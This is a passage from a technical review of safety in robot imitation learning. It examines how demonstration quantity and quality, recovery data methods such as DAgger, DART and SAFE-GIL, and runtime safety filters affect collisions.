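| 80 | 29.5 ± 10.0 | 33.0 ± 13.7 | 58.1 ± 17.9 | 195.6 ± 54.0 |
| 160 | 34.1 ± 10.7 | 62.9 ± 14.3 | 100.1 ± 10.2 | 145.7 ± 90.0 |
| 320 | 43.9 ± 8.4 | 54.8 ± 29.3 | 77.3 ± 44.5 | 97.1 ± 59.0 |

More demonstrations did not reliably make the robots safer, but there is only weak evidence that they made the robots less safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested five methods or settings on the two tasks, giving ten comparisons between 40 and 320 demonstrations. The average cost rose in seven of them, including one for an adversarial imitation method, and fell in three. If data had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, seven or more rises would happen about 17% of the time. The cost did not rise with every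 increase in the number of demonstrations in any of the ten comparisons.

Papadopoulos and Vouros base their case for a steady decline partly on another measure, the average cost plus its spread over the three runs. For SafeQIL in the goal task, it goes from 36.9 to 39.5, 44.8 and 52.3. The spread matters because unpredictable behavior is a safety concern, but three runs give only a very rough estimate of it. They also tuned a setting of each method separately for each dataset size, so some of the differences may come from how well the tuning went.

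A low cost can be misleading here too. With 160 demonstrations, one version of ICRL, a method that infers constraints, avoided hazards but failed at the goal task. Its cost was only 6.6, but its reward was −7.1, compared with 11.7 for the human demonstrators.

The proposed explanation is that the demonstrators' behavior changed over time. Each larger dataset contained the smaller one plus demonstrations from later sessions, so it could pair nearly identical states with different actions. The researchers did not test this directly, but the demonstrators did improve at the pushing task. Their average reward was 7.5 for the first 40 demonstrations and 9.0 for all 320, which means that the last 160 averaged about 9.3. A person who has improved may well steer differently in the same situation.

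Even then, conflict alone doesn't explain why safety would get worse as the dataset grows. If people pass an obstacle on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, the conflict is as strong with 40 demonstrations as with 320. It grows only if the later demonstrations differ from the earlier ones. The harm from conflict also depends on the policy. A network that averages the two routes may hit the obstacle, while one that can represent both may pass it safely. SafeQIL and the methods in these comparisons learn from practice with a task reward as well as from demonstrations, so their results don't carry over directly to behavior cloning. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest giving the network a memory so that it could recognise from the preceding movements which way of driving it is following.

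### An earlier account of data quality

Belkhale and colleagues had already argued that the consistency of the demonstrations matters as well as their variety. They define the quality of a dataset by its result. A dataset is good for a given training method if the trained policy then visits nearly the same states as the demonstrator. They prove that the difference between the two sets of states is at most

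(1/T) Σ (T − t) · D(t),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. D(t) measures how much the policy and the demonstrator disagree about actions in the states that the policy reaches at step t. Both differences are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two probability distributions are identical. In a run of 100 steps, a disagreement at the start has a weight of 1, one halfway through has a weight of 0.5, and one at the last step has a weight of 0.01. Early disagreements count more because they have longer to carry the robot away from the recorded states.

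A demonstrator who pauses for no reason or switches between strategies is harder to predict, which makes D(t) larger. Variety in the states helps if it covers places the policy will reach, but it can also spread a small number of demonstrations too thinly. Belkhale and colleagues analyse a robot whose movements are subject to random noise. If the state has d dimensions, their bound implies that doubling the noise requires about 2^d times as many demonstrations to keep the recorded states equally close to where the robot ends up. That is 8 times as many for the wheeled robot with two coordinates and a heading, and about 16,000 times as many for an arm whose state has 14 dimensions.

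The experiments broadly agree with the theory. More varied states were not always associated with higher success, and in several sets of human demonstrations, less consistent actions were often associated with lower success. The experiments measured task success, so they don't show whether inconsistent demonstrations also cause more collisions.

Their definition has a large gap for safety because it measures how faithfully a policy copies its demonstrator, not whether the demonstrator is safe. If a demonstrator knocks over the same bottle in the same way in every run, a policy could learn this behaviour almost perfectly and visit the same states as the demonstrator. The dataset would then count as excellent, even though it teaches the policy to knock over the bottle.

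### Policies also copy unsafe demonstrations

If 5% of the demonstrations contain a collision, a policy that imitates them perfectly collides in 5% of its runs. Suppose imitation errors add another 10 percentage points with 100 demonstrations, and this addition shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The collision rate is then 15% with 100 demonstrations and 6% with 10,000, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind cannot bring it below 5%.

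The collision rate can rise if the added demonstrations are less safe than the original ones. An engineer might start with 50 careful demonstrations and then hire people to quickly record 450 more. If a fifth of the new ones are unsafe, the share of unsafe demonstrations goes from zero to 18%. The larger dataset may still produce a policy that completes the task more often.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, observed this combination of more completed tasks and less safety. They extended two household robot simulators to keep track of damage. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a force, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what it can tolerate. For forces, the loss at each step is

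damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0),

where Λ is a constant that is larger for fragile objects. People then controlled the robot remotely to record demonstrations of five tasks, such as lifting an egg and pouring water near a laptop. In half of the demonstrations they could see the health of each object on the screen, and in the other half they saw only the ordinary video.

A policy trained on all the demonstrations for wiping a countertop completed the task in every test run, but every object kept a health above 95 in only 35% of those runs. Across the five tasks, policies trained on all the data generally had high completion rates but much lower rates of safe completion. Policies trained only on demonstrations with the health display completed the tasks safely much more often.

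The full dataset contains every demonstration in the safer half, so the comparison shows that adding data can make a policy less safe. People recorded the added demonstrations differently from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. The results also depend on the damage thresholds, which the researchers set by hand for each object.

Pretraining on other data does not guarantee safety either. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, without further training on their tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but avoided all damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs and avoided all damage in 8%.

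Unsafe demonstrations are a less likely explanation for the driving plateau. If the policies had only copied the drivers, about one recorded drive in 14 would contain a collision. Kitchen demonstrations are different because a person controlling a robot remotely may push hard against a shelf without noticing.

### Removing unsafe data or learning from it

Once engineers have measured damage, they can leave the harmful parts of the demonstrations out of training. Balaji and colleagues tried two filters. One dropped every demonstration in which the health of any object fell below 95. The other dropped only steps followed by damage within the next eight, which keeps more data but may also keep the approach that led to the damage. Both filters considerably raised the rate of safe completion but slightly lowered overall completion.

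The first filter also worked on a physical arm. The researchers trained policies in simulation to put a cereal box on a shelf and to pour water, then ran each policy on the arm ten times per task. Policies trained on filtered demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15% of their 20 runs, for example by spilling water on a laptop, compared with 75% for policies trained on demonstrations recorded without the health display. The 95% confidence intervals, about 5 to 36% and 53 to 89%, don't overlap. Task completion rates were similar, at 75% and 70%.

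Filtering out unsafe demonstrations also discards any information they contain about danger. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept collisions in the data but prevented the policy from imitating them. Their robot uses a laser scanner to navigate cluttered rooms. A previously trained policy supplied 200,000 steps of simulated driving, 90% from runs that reached the goal and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

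Their method is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and a reward without further practice. It trains one network to estimate how much reward will follow from each state and action. Steps from collisions enter only this part of the training, where they lower the estimates near obstacles. The policy itself learns from successful runs alone, but each recorded action has the weight

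exp(β · A),

where A is how much better the action is than what is typical in that state, and β is set to 1. An action with A = −2 counts only about a seventh as much as a typical one. The policy therefore pays less attention to successful runs that passed through dangerous places.

The table compares this with three alternatives, each tested in three simulated rooms.

| Training method | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Reached the goal |
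|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning on successes | 13.1 ± 3.7% | 30.7% | 82.2% |
| Offline reinforcement learning on successes | 12.3 ± 2.7% | 27.4% | 83.3% |
| The same, with collisions mixed in | 14.8 ± 3.0% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| The same, with collisions only in the value estimates | 10.9 ± 1.6% | 25.3% | 85.3% |

Mixing the collisions in directly gave the highest collision rate, even though that policy had more data than the one trained on successes. Using them only for the value estimates gave the lowest rate. The order is plausible, and it was the same in the hardest room, but the differences are small. Behavior cloning and the best method had 450 test runs each, so their rates correspond to 59 and 49 collisions. A gap of ten collisions could easily be chance, and it is smaller than the spread Wang and colleagues report for behavior cloning. They also tested physical robots, and only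 the policy from their method finished the routes without a collision, but they describe those tests mainly through example paths.

Collision labels have a larger effect when the robot can practise. In one simulated task, Balaji and colleagues used reinforcement learning to continue training a policy first trained by imitation, and subtracted damage from the reward. The policy's rate of safe completion rose from 20% to 100%. In another task, a similar approach raised the rate only from 13% to 33%.

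Without practice, labels can only change how much weight the policy gives to actions already in the data. If a successful run shows the robot turning away from a wall half a metre earlier than usual, the labels can make the policy imitate that turn more strongly. But the policy still has no example of turning away from the wall if no successful run came near it.

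## Which demonstrations reduce collisions most when only a few can be collected?

Recovery data are demonstrations in which the expert returns to safety from a state close to failure, for example by turning away from a nearby wall. Careful experts rarely produce them on their own, so an engineer has to bring the robot close to failure while the expert is there to respond. The engineer can let a half-trained policy steer the robot into danger, add random noise to the expert's actions, or push the expert towards obstacles. When only ten or twenty runs can be collected, the number of real recoveries in each run matters, and so does how often the robot crashes during collection.

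### Letting the policy make the mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, asks the expert what to do in the states that the learned policy reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced it as a procedure in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and the engineer trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task while a computer records the states it visits.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
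4. The engineer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In a common variant, the expert controls a randomly chosen share of the steps, and this share shrinks each round. Without the expert's help, the poor early policies can fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

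Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track, so falls per lap are a measure of safety. A person supplied the steering, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 training pairs. When the person drove every lap, more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

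The policy in this experiment was only a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image. A richer model might have gained more from the extra expert laps, so the comparison may exaggerate DAgger's advantage. Falls during training were also harmless, because the game put the kart back on the track.

On a real car, step 2 lets a partly trained policy control the car. Step 3 is also hard for a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer well because they feel how the car responds, and a person who only labels states gets no such feedback. If control instead switches at random between the person and the policy, the steering seems to lag, and people change how they drive to compensate.

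In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes the wheel, drives back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the stretches the person drives go into the dataset, so nearly all the added data shows recoveries.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and with collecting more ordinary demonstrations, on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Every method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labelled states, and then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, collisions and road departures per metre fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with either alternative. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth, its policy was choosing more than half of the actions. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this made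 the controls seem to lag and so spoiled the person's labels, but they did not test this directly.

Kelly and colleagues evaluated each policy on only eight road layouts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Counting labels also understates the human effort HG-DAgger requires, because the person has to watch the whole drive but only their actions during takeovers are counted. Kelly and colleagues say the method does not suit tasks in which a human can't quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation.

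### Adding noise to the expert's actions

In noise injection methods, such as the one Zhang and colleagues analyse, a computer disturbs the expert's actions and records the expert's corrections. The policy never has to drive during data collection, and the engineer has to train the policy only once, after the data is collected.

Independent noise at every step mostly cancels out. Suppose the wheeled robot makes ten decisions a second, and the computer adds uniform noise of up to 0.6 radians per second in either direction. Over two seconds without correction, this would typically change the heading by about 9 degrees. A steady push in one direction averaging 0.3 radians per second would change it by 34 degrees. An expert under this noise therefore mostly records small corrections near the usual path.

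Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise by measuring the policy's own errors:

1. The expert records a few demonstrations, and the engineer trains a policy on them.
2. On other demonstrations, the computer compares the policy's actions with the expert's and calculates the covariance of the differences, Σ = average of (π(x) − π\*(x))(π(x) − π\*(x))ᵀ, where π is the policy and π\* the expert.
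3. The engineer guesses how large the final policy's errors will be and scales Σ to match.
4. The expert records more demonstrations while the computer adds Gaussian noise with this covariance, and the engineer retrains on everything.

The covariance measures how large the errors are in each component of the action and which errors tend to occur together. If a policy steers badly but controls its speed well, DART adds noise mainly to the steering.

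On four simulated walking robots, DART did about as well as DAgger, and it reduced performance much less during data collection. For a simulated humanoid, the expert earned only 5% less reward with DART's noise added, whereas the policies that DAgger had to run earned over 80% less than the expert. A humanoid earning that little is probably falling often, though reward doesn't directly measure falls.

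The size of the noise mattered a great deal. When Laskey and colleagues drew covariances at random and scaled them well, the policies matched DART's. Too much or too little noise could make the errors far larger. Measuring the right size is useful in practice because engineers seldom know it in advance.

Laskey and colleagues also tested DART with four human supervisors, who taught a Toyota robot to push food items aside until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each policy was trained on 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. The average success rate was 79% with DART and 49% with behavior cloning. Doubling the noise lowered DART's rate to 72%, possibly because the supervisors found the robot harder to control. A run counted as a success if the robot identified the bottle and had a clear path to it, so we can't tell from these results whether the robot knocked anything over on the way.

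DART leaves a safety gap because it matches the noise to the size of the policy's errors without accounting for where those errors would do harm. The wheeled robot gets the same noise on open floor as beside a wall.

### Measuring how close a state is to an unavoidable collision

Ciftci and colleagues needed a measure of how dangerous each state is so they could direct the disturbance toward dangerous states. Distance to the nearest obstacle is inadequate, because a robot half a metre from a wall is safe if it is driving parallel to the wall but too close if it is facing it.

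Their method, SAFE-GIL, uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory. It imagines a game between a controller that wants to keep the robot safe and an opponent that interferes with the controls. The value of a state x is the closest the robot will come to the failure set if both play perfectly:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l reached from x onwards.

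Here the function l is positive in safe states and zero or negative in the failure set. The opponent can add at most a fixed amount, the disturbance bound, to the control.

A computer finds V by working backwards. It starts with V(x) = l(x) everywhere and then repeatedly applies

V(x) ← min( l(x), max over controls, min over disturbances, of V(next state) )

until the values stop changing. Each pass lets danger spread to the states that lead to it. For the wheeled robot, Ciftci and colleagues used a grid with 101 points for each coordinate and for the heading, which makes about a million states. The calculation took less than 25 seconds for each bound.

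The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. From inside it, the opponent can force a collision whatever the controller does.

A long straight wall shows what these values look like. If the opponent can add 0.6 radians per second, the controller can count on only 0.4 of the wheeled robot's usual 1 radian per second, so the tightest guaranteed turn has a radius of 2.5 metres. At distance D from the wall and heading towards it at an angle φ (0 degrees is parallel and 90 degrees is head-on), the robot's value is

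V = D − 2.5·(1 − cos φ).

A robot facing the wall from 3 metres away has a value of 0.5 metres. At 2 metres, its value is −0.5 metres, so it is inside the tube. Without an opponent, it would need only 1 metre to turn away. The disturbance bound therefore acts as an allowance for steering errors, and a larger bound makes the tube bigger.

### Pushing the expert towards danger

Once V is known, it is easy to find the worst disturbance, which is the one that makes V fall fastest. This is the disturbance that minimises ∇V · f, where f is the state's rate of change. The opponent can affect only the wheeled robot's turning rate, so the worst disturbance is a turn at the full bound towards whichever heading has the lower value. For example, V is 1 when the robot is driving parallel to the wall and 1 metre from it. A turn of 45 degrees towards the wall would lower V to 0.27, so the disturbance pushes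 the robot towards the wall.

SAFE-GIL collects demonstrations as follows:

1. The robot begins from a random starting state.
2. At each step, the expert chooses an action.
3. The computer looks up the worst disturbance for the current state and scales it by a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The robot carries out the sum of the expert's action and the disturbance.
5. The dataset stores the state together with the action the expert chose.

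The engineer then trains an ordinary behavior cloning policy on the result, so the method changes the data and leaves the training alone.

Random scaling avoids a full-strength push at every step, which could drive the robot too close to a crash and make data collection unsafe. It also produces recoveries from pushes of many sizes, which is useful because the size of the policy's errors isn't known in advance. With a bound of 0.6, the push averages 0.3, and at that strength the robot could turn within about 1.4 metres. In practice, the robot can therefore still recover from many states inside the tube.

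As with random noise, the dataset has to store the expert's own action. Suppose the expert commands a turn away from the wall at 0.5 radians per second and the disturbance adds 0.3 towards it, so the robot turns away at only 0.2. If the dataset stored 0.2, the policy would learn to turn away from walls too slowly. These errors would not average out as they would with zero-mean noise, because the disturbances always push towards danger.

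Ciftci and colleagues calculate the disturbance against an ideal safety controller, although their expert is also trying to reach a goal. Calculating it for the actual expert would require asking the expert what it would do in every state on the grid. A disturbance calculated against the ideal controller can also be reused for any expert. But an expert that reacts later than the ideal controller can crash from states outside the tube, so a positive value does not guarantee a safe recording session.

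### Replacing the grid with samples

A grid becomes impractical as the number of state dimensions grows. With 101 points per dimension, four dimensions need about 100 million grid points and six need about a trillion. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) puts the practical limit at five or six dimensions. The grid method also needs equations for the robot's motion, which engineers don't have for a robot they can only run in a simulator.

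Their version, MPC-SafeGIL, uses the same reasoning as the wall example. The safest controller and the opponent always push in opposite directions, so they can be combined into a single control whose limit is the maximum control minus the disturbance bound. This turns a two-player game into an ordinary search for the safest action. Qiu and colleagues derive the simplification for robots whose motion depends linearly on the control, and use it as an approximation for others.

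At each step, the computer generates hundreds of random control sequences within the smaller limit and simulates them in parallel. It scores each sequence by the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle, then takes a weighted average of the safest few. The disturbance pushes against the first action in that average, so if the safest action is to turn left, it pushes right.

Qiu and colleagues checked the approximation against the grid method in 100,000 states of a wheeled robot, with a bound of 0.5, and report a mean squared error of 0.19, which they describe as low. Both methods always choose a disturbance of 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the squared error is 1 whenever they choose opposite directions. If the error is in radians per second, the methods disagreed about the direction in about 19% of states. Some of these disagreements are probably harmless. For example, when a robot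 is heading for the middle of an obstacle, a push to either side may be almost equally bad.

### How many demonstrations the push can save

In the navigation task, the wheeled robot trained with SAFE-GIL reached the goal without a collision in about 60% of runs after 2 demonstrations and about 87% after 10. Ciftci and colleagues report that plain behavior cloning needed more than five times as many demonstrations (over 10) to match the first rate and more than twice as many (over 20) to match the second. The gap between the two methods was largest with the fewest demonstrations.

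The failure figures include missed goals, so they are not collision rates. The tests also concentrated on starting points directly in front of an obstacle, so the saving might be smaller on an emptier floor.

Both kinds of random noise did about as well as no noise, which fits the argument that independent disturbances mostly cancel out. The argument also fits the recorded states, since the expert under SAFE-GIL visited low-value states that never appeared in the ordinary demonstrations, however many the researchers collected.

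SAFE-GIL also beat DAgger when data were scarce, but DAgger's first five rounds in the navigation test consisted of ordinary expert demonstrations. If each round added one run, DAgger could not have differed from behavior cloning until the sixth round. The researchers also combined the two methods by disturbing both the expert and, later, the policy. In the taxiing task described below, the combined method learned to recover near the runway's edge and still performed well along the centerline.

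Qiu and colleagues counted collisions separately. Their simulated four-legged robot had to walk 10 metres past cylinders of random size and position, using 92 input numbers that included laser scanner readings. They trained ten policies at each dataset size and tested each one 20 times in an unfamiliar layout. MPC-SafeGIL collided less often than behavior cloning at every dataset size, and again the difference was largest with few demonstrations. Random noise did not help. DART helped somewhat, which suggests that fitting the noise to the policy's errors helps even when the noise is chosen without regard to danger.

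Qiu and colleagues also tried GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that trains the policy in the simulator. A second network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy is rewarded when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, GAIL collided about as rarely as MPC-SafeGIL, but it often circled the obstacles or missed the goal. With more demonstrations, its collision rate rose. Qiu and colleagues explain that it had begun to copy the expert's direct routes between the obstacles, and that its reward did not penalise collisions. GAIL began taking these routes before it was precise enough to follow them safely.

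### When the expert gives bad advice

All these methods assume that the expert can choose good actions in the states it is shown. That assumption fails for a simulated race car whose policy had to complete two laps using a laser scanner. The expert was a simple program that steers towards the nearest of a series of points along the track. The program works well close to its intended line but can produce violent manoeuvres from an arbitrary position.

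DAgger collected the expert program's advice at positions off its usual line, and the resulting policy was worse than one from plain behavior cloning. The MPC-SafeGIL policy travelled furthest and had the lowest collision rate. MPC-SafeGIL also collects the expert's actions off its usual line, but in this task the disturbances it added were limited to 20% of the maximum control, and the expert steered throughout. This probably kept the car in places where the expert's advice was still sensible.

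Random noise improved safety on the race track, but not in the walking task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that at high speed even slight disturbances carry the car into new situations. On a track that none of the policies had seen, MPC-SafeGIL's best policy drove 68 metres on average before it crashed or finished the lap. The best policy trained with Gaussian noise averaged 49 metres, and the best from behavior cloning averaged 26.

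### How hard to push

The engineer has to choose the disturbance bound, and the results depend heavily on it. For the four-legged robot, Qiu and colleagues report collision rates of 37%, 34% and 19% at bounds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of the robot's maximum control. Most of the reduction came between 0.5 and 0.7. In the navigation and taxiing tasks, success rates rose with the bound.

The 19% figure for the four-legged robot conflicts with another in the same paper. Qiu and colleagues write that 80 demonstrations reduced the collision rate to about 25%, also with a bound of 0.7. They don't state how many demonstrations were used for the 19% figure. It may come from a larger dataset, so 19 to 25% is the safer summary.

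Ciftci and colleagues made their taxiing test deliberately hard. A simulated Cessna has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline, controlled by a policy that sees only images from a camera on the wing. Test runs began 5 to 7 metres off the centreline, with the aircraft heading 30 to 60 degrees towards the edge, while ordinary demonstrations began within 5 metres and at no more than 30 degrees. The test therefore measures how well a policy recovers from a dangerous start, rather than how often it would leave the runway in normal operation.

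According to the motion model, the aircraft could always recover. In the worst starting state, it has 3 metres to spare, and with full steering it would drift only another 1.6 metres before it was parallel to the runway. The policies that failed had not learned to steer hard enough or soon enough. Ciftci and colleagues believe the disturbance helped by taking the expert close to the markings at the side of the runway, so the policy learned to turn back when they came into view.

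Harder pushing worsened task performance. The wheeled robot's task cost, which combines distance to the goal, closeness to obstacles and control effort, was about 5% higher at a bound of 0.6 than with behavior cloning. The aircraft took up to about 10% longer to reach the end of the runway because it weaved. The expert had spent so much time recovering near the runway's edges that the dataset contained few examples of following the centreline.

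Both figures cover successful runs only. A safer policy completes some difficult runs that a worse policy would have failed, and those runs are likely to be slow. Part of the apparent slowdown may therefore come from comparing different sets of runs. Leaving some demonstrations undisturbed would be a more direct remedy for the weaving. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of random noise, half of the runs are clean.

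Beyond some point, more disturbance must do harm. If the opponent could match the robot's maximum control, it could cancel any correction, and the expert would start to crash during the recordings. Both groups of researchers warn about this, but performance in all three tasks was still improving at the strongest disturbance they report, so the results don't show where that point is. Ciftci and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the policy's measured errors. This would use DART's idea to set the size of the disturbance and reachability to set its direction.

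### Tests on a real drone

Qiu and colleagues also tested their method on a real quadrotor, a Crazyflie, whose policy received only the readings of eight distance sensors and an estimate of the drone's velocity. They collected all the demonstrations in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and then transferred the policies to the drone. In simulated tests from 100 starting positions, the safety rate was 73% for MPC-SafeGIL and 41% for behavior cloning. In the real flights, MPC-SafeGIL completed 9 of 12 runs without a collision, and behavior cloning completed 3 of 12. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 4% of such experiments.

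Some of the behavior cloning policy's nine failures may not have been crashes. Qiu and colleagues describe a recurring problem in which the drone correctly backed away from an obstacle but then kept flying backwards, even when a gap had opened in front of it. This is a task failure, though the drone can also hit something behind it. The ordinary demonstrations contained very little backward flight, so the policy had few examples of what to do next. The disturbance often forced the expert to retreat, and the policy trained on demonstrations with the disturbance could back away, turn and fly through the gap.

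Twelve real flights are too few to support the researchers' further conclusion that behavior cloning lost safety in the move from simulation to reality. Its success rate fell from 41% to 25% while MPC-SafeGIL's held steady, but a policy that succeeds 41% of the time would complete three or fewer of 12 runs about one time in five. A replay of one real crash gives better evidence. When the researchers started the behavior cloning policy in the simulator from just before the crash point, it avoided the obstacle, so differences between the real drone and the simulated one contributed to that crash.

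### What an engineer needs before using these methods

SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL push the robot towards danger, so they need a function l that defines the failure set and a model or simulator of the robot's motion. They need these only while recording, and the taxiing policy afterwards worked from images alone. Walls and runway edges are easy to describe with such a function. Describing how close an arm is to spilling water on a laptop is much harder, although a simulator that tracks damage, like the one Balaji and colleagues built, might partly solve this. Failures that the engineer leaves out of the set get no extra recovery data, so pushing a robot towards walls won't teach it to stop dropping what it carries.

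Recording near obstacles is also dangerous on real hardware. *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (Oh, Murooka and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots exploring by themselves to gather data often collide in tight tasks such as inserting a peg, and someone then has to reset the scene by hand. In the paper's approach, a person demonstrates the task once and marks how precise the robot has to be, and the robot then safely generates more data by itself. The reported success rates are higher than with human demonstrations alone. For SAFE-GIL on a physical robot, an engineer could switch off the disturbance whenever V drops below a margin such as half a metre. This would make recording safer but remove the most dangerous recoveries from the dataset, so those are better collected in a simulator.

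The evidence for aiming disturbances at danger comes from two studies that share two authors, Ciftci and Bansal, who also set up the rival methods for their comparisons. Tuning can matter a lot in such comparisons, as DART's sensitivity to the size of the noise shows. Experiments by other groups, including those with the kart and the two-lane road, support the broader claim that recovery data reduce violations. But in those experiments the policy reached dangerous states on its own, so they do not test whether deliberate disturbances work better. Comparing SAFE-GIL with HG-DAgger for the same hours of expert time would be especially useful, because both aim to fill the dataset with recoveries.

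Such a comparison would need human experts. In the navigation, taxiing, walking and racing tasks, and in the simulated flights that trained the Crazyflie, the expert was a computer program that reacts immediately and is unaffected by stress. A person would have to drive a robot that keeps pulling towards the nearest obstacle. Kelly and colleagues observe that pilots often overcorrect when they sense that they are losing authority over an aircraft. If drivers did the same, the dataset would include their overcorrections as examples of correct responses.

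## Can a safety filter make up for too little data?

A safety filter overrides the policy at runtime when the policy is about to cause a violation. An engineer can add one to a trained policy, however few demonstrations it was trained on. At each step, the policy proposes an action and the filter checks whether that action leads towards the failure set. If it does, the robot carries out a safer action instead.

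### How a filter decides

A reachability filter looks up the value function V(x), which gives the closest the robot will come to the failure set if it steers as safely as possible. Ciftci and colleagues also used this function to choose their disturbances. The filter lets the policy control the robot while V is positive and switches to the safest control when V gets close to zero. For the wheeled robot at distance D from a long wall and heading towards it at an angle φ, V = D − (1 − cos φ) in metres if there is no disturbance. If the robot is driving straight at the wall, the filter intervenes when the robot is 1 metre away and turns it at the full 1 radian per second.

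A control barrier function leads to a more gradual intervention. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, describe it as a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In every state where h is not negative, the robot's action must also satisfy

(h(next state) − h(state)) / Δt + α(h(state)) ≥ 0,

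where Δt is the length of a step and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = 2h and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, h can lose at most a fifth of its value per step, so it never drops below zero.

For the wheeled robot, V can serve as h. When the robot turns away from the wall at ω radians per second, V falls at a rate of (1 − ω)·sin φ, so with α(h) = 2h the filter requires (1 − ω)·sin φ ≤ 2V. A robot facing the wall may drive straight ahead when it is 1.5 metres away, must turn at at least 0.5 radians per second at 1.25 metres, and must turn at the full rate at 1 metre.

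The distance D would not work as h, even though it separates safe positions from collisions perfectly. A robot facing the wall approaches it at 1 metre per second whatever its turning rate, so the inequality would allow it to drive straight until it was half a metre away. Closer than that, no turning rate satisfies the inequality, and the robot hits the wall. A valid barrier function must leave at least one acceptable action in every state classified as safe.

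A third kind of filter simulates the proposed actions and keeps a backup plan. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, built one that works in rounds:

1. The policy proposes its next 32 actions, of which the robot will carry out the first 8 or 16.
2. The filter calculates the space the robot would sweep through during those first actions and checks that it contains no obstacle.
3. A planner looks for a manoeuvre that would bring the robot to a safe stop afterwards.
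4. If both checks succeed, the robot carries out the actions and the filter stores the stopping manoeuvre. Otherwise the robot carries out the manoeuvre stored in the previous round.

So the robot always has a stopping maneuver that the filter has already checked. For a robot arm, the second step checks the whole movement, because checking only separate positions could miss a thin object between two of them, such as the stem of a wine glass.

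### What the guarantee depends on

The filter needs a correct model of the robot's motion, the robot's true state and a complete description of the failure set. The robot must also start in a state from which it can stay safe. If all of this holds, the policy can't cause a violation, so

P(violation) ≤ P(at least one of these conditions fails during the run).

This bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations or the policy's error, so a network with random weights would be as safe as a well-trained one. However, it would hardly ever finish the task.

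Jung and colleagues' maze experiment comes close to this extreme. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching the walls or breaking a speed limit. With only the backup planner, which does not learn from demonstrations, the robot never collided and reached the goal in 58% of runs. When the planner served only as the backup for a learned policy, the robot still never collided and reached the goal in 97% of runs. The filter also intervened less often when the policy had trained for longer, although the training did not reward safety.

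### When the filter has to estimate the state

Ciftci and colleagues tested a reachability filter on their simulated taxiing aircraft, whose policy takes only camera images as input. They first gave the filter the aircraft's true position and heading. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway, but the aircraft did not return to the centreline. The behavior cloning policy had never learned to recover, and it resumed control whenever the filter stopped intervening. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations turned the aircraft back much earlier and returned it to the centreline.

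A real aircraft would have to estimate its state. When the researchers trained an estimator on images from the expert's demonstrations, the aircraft left the runway about as often with the filter as without it. With a second estimator, trained on 10,000 labelled images spread evenly over the possible states, it left the runway only slightly less often than with no filter. In an example they show, the filter using this second estimator intervened too late and too little.

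The first estimator probably failed for the same reason as the policy. The expert seldom went near the edge of the runway, so the estimator had few images from the places where the filter was meant to compensate for missing data. The second result is harder to explain because the images in that case did cover the edges. Ciftci and colleagues attribute it to estimation errors but don't report how large the errors were.

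If the estimator places the aircraft even 1 metre closer to the centreline than it is, a filter that intervenes when the estimated V reaches zero will start to steer 1 metre too late, and the aircraft will leave the runway by about that much. The engineer could make the filter intervene at V = 1 metre instead. This works only if the estimator is never wrong by more than a metre, and the engineer needs labelled images from near the edge to show that.

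### When the motion model is wrong

On a real Crazyflie drone, the filter had an estimate of the state and a separate value function for each arrangement of obstacles, but its motion model was too simple. The model left out the short time the drone takes to tilt after receiving a command.

| Obstacles in the first and second row | Behavior cloning | Behavior cloning with filter | SAFE-GIL without filter |
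|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20% collisions | 0% | 0% |
| 2 and 2 | 60% collisions | 40% | 0% |

Ciftci and colleagues flew each unfiltered policy five times per layout. If they did the same with the filter, its benefit in the second layout was one fewer collision. The table is therefore weak evidence of how much the filter helps, but even one collision shows that the guarantee did not hold.

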